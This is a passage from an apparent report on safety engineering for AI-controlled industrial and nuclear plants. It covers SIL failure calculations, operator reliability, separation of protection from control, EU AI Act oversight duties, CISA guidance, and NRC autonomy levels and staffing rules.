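The function would fail about once in 114 emergencies, which barely puts it in SIL 2. If it were tested every two years, its average probability of failure would double to 0.018 and it would drop to SIL 1. With monthly tests, the probability would be 0.0007, which is in the range for SIL 3.

This assumes that the test finds every failure. If the yearly test misses a tenth of them, the missed failures accumulate. Over ten years, the average probability would be about 0.017, so a function calculated as SIL 2 would actually perform at SIL 1.

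The calculation covers only random hardware failures. If an engineer sets the limit to 215 °C by mistake, the function will fail every time, however often technicians test the valve. To decide whether a function qualifies for a level, engineers must therefore consider more than its failure figure. According to ABB's *SIL Methodology Brochure*, they must also consider how the equipment is arranged, including whether it can tolerate a fault, and how well the design process guards against mistakes.

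### An operator who fails one time in ten

Engineers work out how reliable a shutdown function must be by listing everything else that could prevent the accident. The list often includes an operator responding to an alarm, and engineers commonly assume that the operator will fail about one time in ten.

Suppose the reactor overheats dangerously once in ten years, and the company will accept one explosion in 10,000 years. The shutdown function alone would reduce the risk to one explosion in about 1,140 years, which misses the target. If an alarm at 188 °C also gives the operator a chance to cut the steam, and she succeeds nine times out of ten, the risk falls to one explosion in about 11,400 years, which meets it.

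On these figures, the shutdown function is about 11 times as reliable as the operator. But engineers calculate the function's figure from the failure rates of its parts, while the operator's one in ten is a convention, and human performance varies greatly. An operator with 20 minutes, one clear alarm and a practised response will probably do better than one in ten. The operators at Three Mile Island, who faced more than 100 alarms, did worse. Engineers usually count on an operator only if she has enough time and a written procedure for the alarm.

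Multiplying the two figures is also valid only if the operator and the shutdown function fail independently. If the alarm and the shutdown function share a sensor that is stuck at 172 °C, the operator gets no alarm and the shutdown function leaves the steam on.

The figures also count only failures to act. They leave out harmful actions by operators, such as cutting back the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island, and useful actions that operators take without an alarm. The comparison supports using automatic equipment to take a known action at a known limit, but it is poor evidence that a plant would be safer without an operator.

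### Why protection stays separate

A control system can cause the emergency that the protection system has to stop. If one computer did both jobs, a single fault could overheat the reactor and prevent the shutdown.

Even a small overlap between the control system and the shutdown function can make an explosion much more likely. Suppose the control system fails and overheats the reactor once in ten years. With a fully separate shutdown function and no operator, the reactor would explode about once in 1,140 years. If one in twenty of the control system's failures also disabled the shutdown function, it would explode about once in 170 years.

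IEC 61511 requires companies to keep the protection system separate from and independent of the control system, unless the control system also meets the standard. Companies may assume that an ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of ten at most, about the same as an operator. They also may not assume that it will cause a dangerous situation less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Sizewell B went further by adding a second protection system that used no computers.

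Keeping protection separate from control also saves engineers work. They retest predictive controllers and retrain learning programs when a plant changes. If the same program also protected the plant, they would have to prove that program safe again each time. A separate rule that cuts off steam at 195 °C can stay the same for years.

A learning controller can therefore run a plant without having a safety integrity level of its own, provided that the protection system does not depend on it. Yokogawa's programs at Yokkaichi and Fadhili ran this way, alongside the existing safety equipment. But the controller still affects how often the plant needs protection. If it runs the reactor closer to its limits and causes dangerous overheating once a year instead of once every ten years, explosions become ten times as likely, even with the same shutdown function. Engineers would have to record how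 often the plant reaches its shutdown limits and revise the calculation. They would also have to look for hazards that the protection system does not cover, as at Chernobyl, where the system took no account of the reactivity margin.

Putting a learning program inside the protection system is much harder. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. Engineers would need about 460 tests without a failure to show with 99 per cent confidence that a program meets even the minimum for SIL 2, by the calculation used earlier for nuclear software. They might have to repeat the tests whenever they retrained the program.

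### The EU AI Act: which plants it covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI. This category includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble describes such components as systems that protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its two examples are fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres and systems that monitor water pressure.

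Refineries and chemical works are not on the list. AI in these plants may still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws regulate, such as pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres, and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product.

Applied to systems like those already described, the 2024 text would probably give these results:

| System, if used in the EU | High-risk? | Reason |
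|---|---|---|
| AI that closes a valve when a gas network reaches a dangerous pressure | Yes | It protects the supply of gas |
| AI that connects shunt reactors when grid voltage is too high | Unclear | It protects the grid, but the grid may also need it to function |
| Google's cooling program | Probably not | Its job is to save energy, and separate controls enforce the limits |
| Evonik's dashboard | Probably not | It saves steam in a chemical works |
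| AI that shuts off heat to a pressurised reactor | Possibly | The law on pressure equipment may require an outside assessment |

The boundary is odd from a safety engineer's point of view, because a small town's heating network could be on the critical-infrastructure list while a large refinery is not. A company can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task.

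### What Article 14 asks of a supervisor

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that sells the system, to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the supervisors must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much;
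- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The company that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because operators who feel they have to ask before stopping a controller, as some did at Yokkaichi, are less able to intervene than the design suggests.

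The duty about over-reliance is easier to include in a training course than to fulfil. In experiments, people checked automation less when they trusted it, and a warning gives an operator no new way to tell whether 183 °C is the right temperature. A second sensor or a record of the program's past mistakes would help her more.

Under a later amendment, the high-risk duties will begin on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, and later for AI in regulated products. Under the 2024 text, systems already in use when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private company that installs a controller before the duties begin might never have to meet Article 14, unless retraining or an upgrade counts as such a change.

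### Advice from cyber-security agencies

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

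The agencies give their firmest warning about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". These models can invent plausible information, and the agencies doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. According to CISA, companies typically use predictive machine learning near the equipment and language models on the business side, sometimes with data copied from the plant. Honeywell's assistant uses language models closer to the plant than is typical, but it only gives advice.

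The guidance also tells companies to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop", because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI has control, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the plant's state to bring a person back into the decision. In the reactor, the program might choose any set point between 178 °C and 184 °C but need the operator's approval to go higher. It might also need her approval for any change while readings from two temperature sensors differ by more than 2 °C.

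This approach falls between level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer waits for approval, and level 6, where it acts unless someone objects. It saves the operator from approving hundreds of routine changes, but engineers must know in advance which changes are dangerous.

Other recommendations address familiar problems:

- Before buying AI, a company should check whether an established technology would do the job, as Sun Oil wanted to do with computers in 1959.
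- If the AI fails or performs badly, the plant should return to ordinary automation or manual control.
- Operators should practise checking the AI against other evidence, including what they can see, hear or feel.
- Contracts with vendors should set out when the operator can turn AI features off.
- Companies should define who is responsible for what, to avoid confusion about liability after an accident.

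The agencies hold that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety, whatever tools they use. They acknowledge that most AI standards are written for office systems and that it is unclear whether methods for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants.

### Levels of autonomy in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own scale. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, sets out five "notional" levels:

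| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI |
| 1 | People, with AI used for work that does not affect the plant's safety, security or control |
| 2 | People, who check and carry out AI recommendations that could affect them |
| 3 | AI, with people overseeing it |
| 4 | AI, without human intervention or oversight |

The change from advice to control comes between levels 2 and 3. Unlike Sheridan and Verplank, the NRC also considers what is at stake, so advice about office paperwork and advice about the reactor fall on different levels. It expects that higher levels may need closer scrutiny.

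The NRC distinguishes automation from autonomy. A conventional protection system is automatic because it follows fixed rules when a reading passes a limit. In an autonomous system, training on data determines when the system acts and what it does. An engineer can check a written rule such as "trip at 195 °C" and dispute the number, but a trained program may contain no such rule.

These levels are only a planning aid, since the NRC's binding requirements are in laws, regulations, licences and orders. The agency published another AI plan in September 2025. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires the agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The new term refers to the same technologies.

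An NRC data scientist said a review had found the agency's regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). Nuclear Engineering International reports that existing guides for safety software were adequate for AI but might need additions, and that other guides imply only certified professionals may do certain radiation-safety tasks.

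### How many operators a reactor needs

The NRC's staffing rules affect the division of work more directly than its AI levels do. At conventional US nuclear stations, section 50.54 of the regulations requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. It also prohibits automatic load following, in which a station's output changes automatically in response to outside signals (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). A grid computer can raise a gas-fired station's output by 50 MW, but at a nuclear station a person has to make the change.

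New rules called Part 53 relax both restrictions for plants licensed under them. They took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Companies can base the number of licensed operators on an analysis of the plant, and load following is allowed with suitable safeguards. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* describes a category for plants that can meet the safety criteria in an accident without relying on human action. Their operators work under a general licence instead of individual ones. By comparison, conventional nuclear plants usually need to manage without an operator for only about 30 minutes after a fault.

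The NRC has proposed going further for very small reactors. *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), known as Part 57, covers designs that might supply remote communities or military bases. It would let applicants include equipment and procedures for operating a reactor from another site or autonomously. An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule.

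To qualify, a company would have to show that an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). The reactor could contain no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material. The NRC would also consider whether the design could prevent or limit accidents without active equipment or an operator. The case for fewer operators therefore depends much more on the reactor's size and physics than on how well its software makes decisions.

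Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet under Part 57. Suppose she supervises ten reactors and each needs her attention 5 per cent of the time. If these times are independent, two or more reactors will need her at once about 9 per cent of the time. They may not be, because a storm or a software fault could affect all ten together. Overlapping demands would matter little if the reactors could safely wait, which is why the entry criteria are important.

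The rules for larger plants may also change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting much of its older licensing framework. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency aimed to consider a final version around the end of the year.

### When decisions outpace the supervisor

An operator can stop a bad decision only if she can notice the problem, find the cause and act early enough for the plant to respond before any harm occurs. Suppose the reactor's alarm sounds at 188 °C and the temperature is rising by 0.5 °C a minute. She has 14 minutes before it reaches 195 °C. If she needs six minutes to find the cause and cut the steam, and the coil goes on heating for another four, she can succeed. If the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute, she has three and a half minutes and will fail, even with a working stop button.

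Operators cannot usefully approve or cancel decisions when events move as fast as they did in the 2025 Spanish blackout. Operators and engineers can decide beforehand what the equipment may do, at which readings it must act and when it must hand over to a simpler system. They can also examine its decisions afterwards and change the limits.

Article 14 may allow people to supervise a system by setting limits in advance, because it does not require a person to approve every decision and the oversight it requires depends on the system's autonomy and use. But its duties do not yet apply, so no authority has had to decide under the Act whether such limits amount to effective oversight. If they do, much of the responsibility lies with the engineers and managers who set them. If a company simply puts an operator beside a stop button, she could be blamed for events she had no time to prevent.

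The stop button also helps only if other equipment is ready to take over safely. A power grid, for example, still has to balance supply and demand every second after its operators switch off an AI program.

The number of decisions is an obstacle, as well as their speed. A predictive controller that acts once a minute makes 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift. An operator who took five minutes to check each one could check at most 96 and would have no time for anything else. She would also lack the information to judge many of them. For decisions that are safe but possibly wasteful, a company could alternate between the program and the old rules from day to day, as Luo's team did in two buildings. It could then use the energy bills to find mistakes that an operator could not have seen on the screen.
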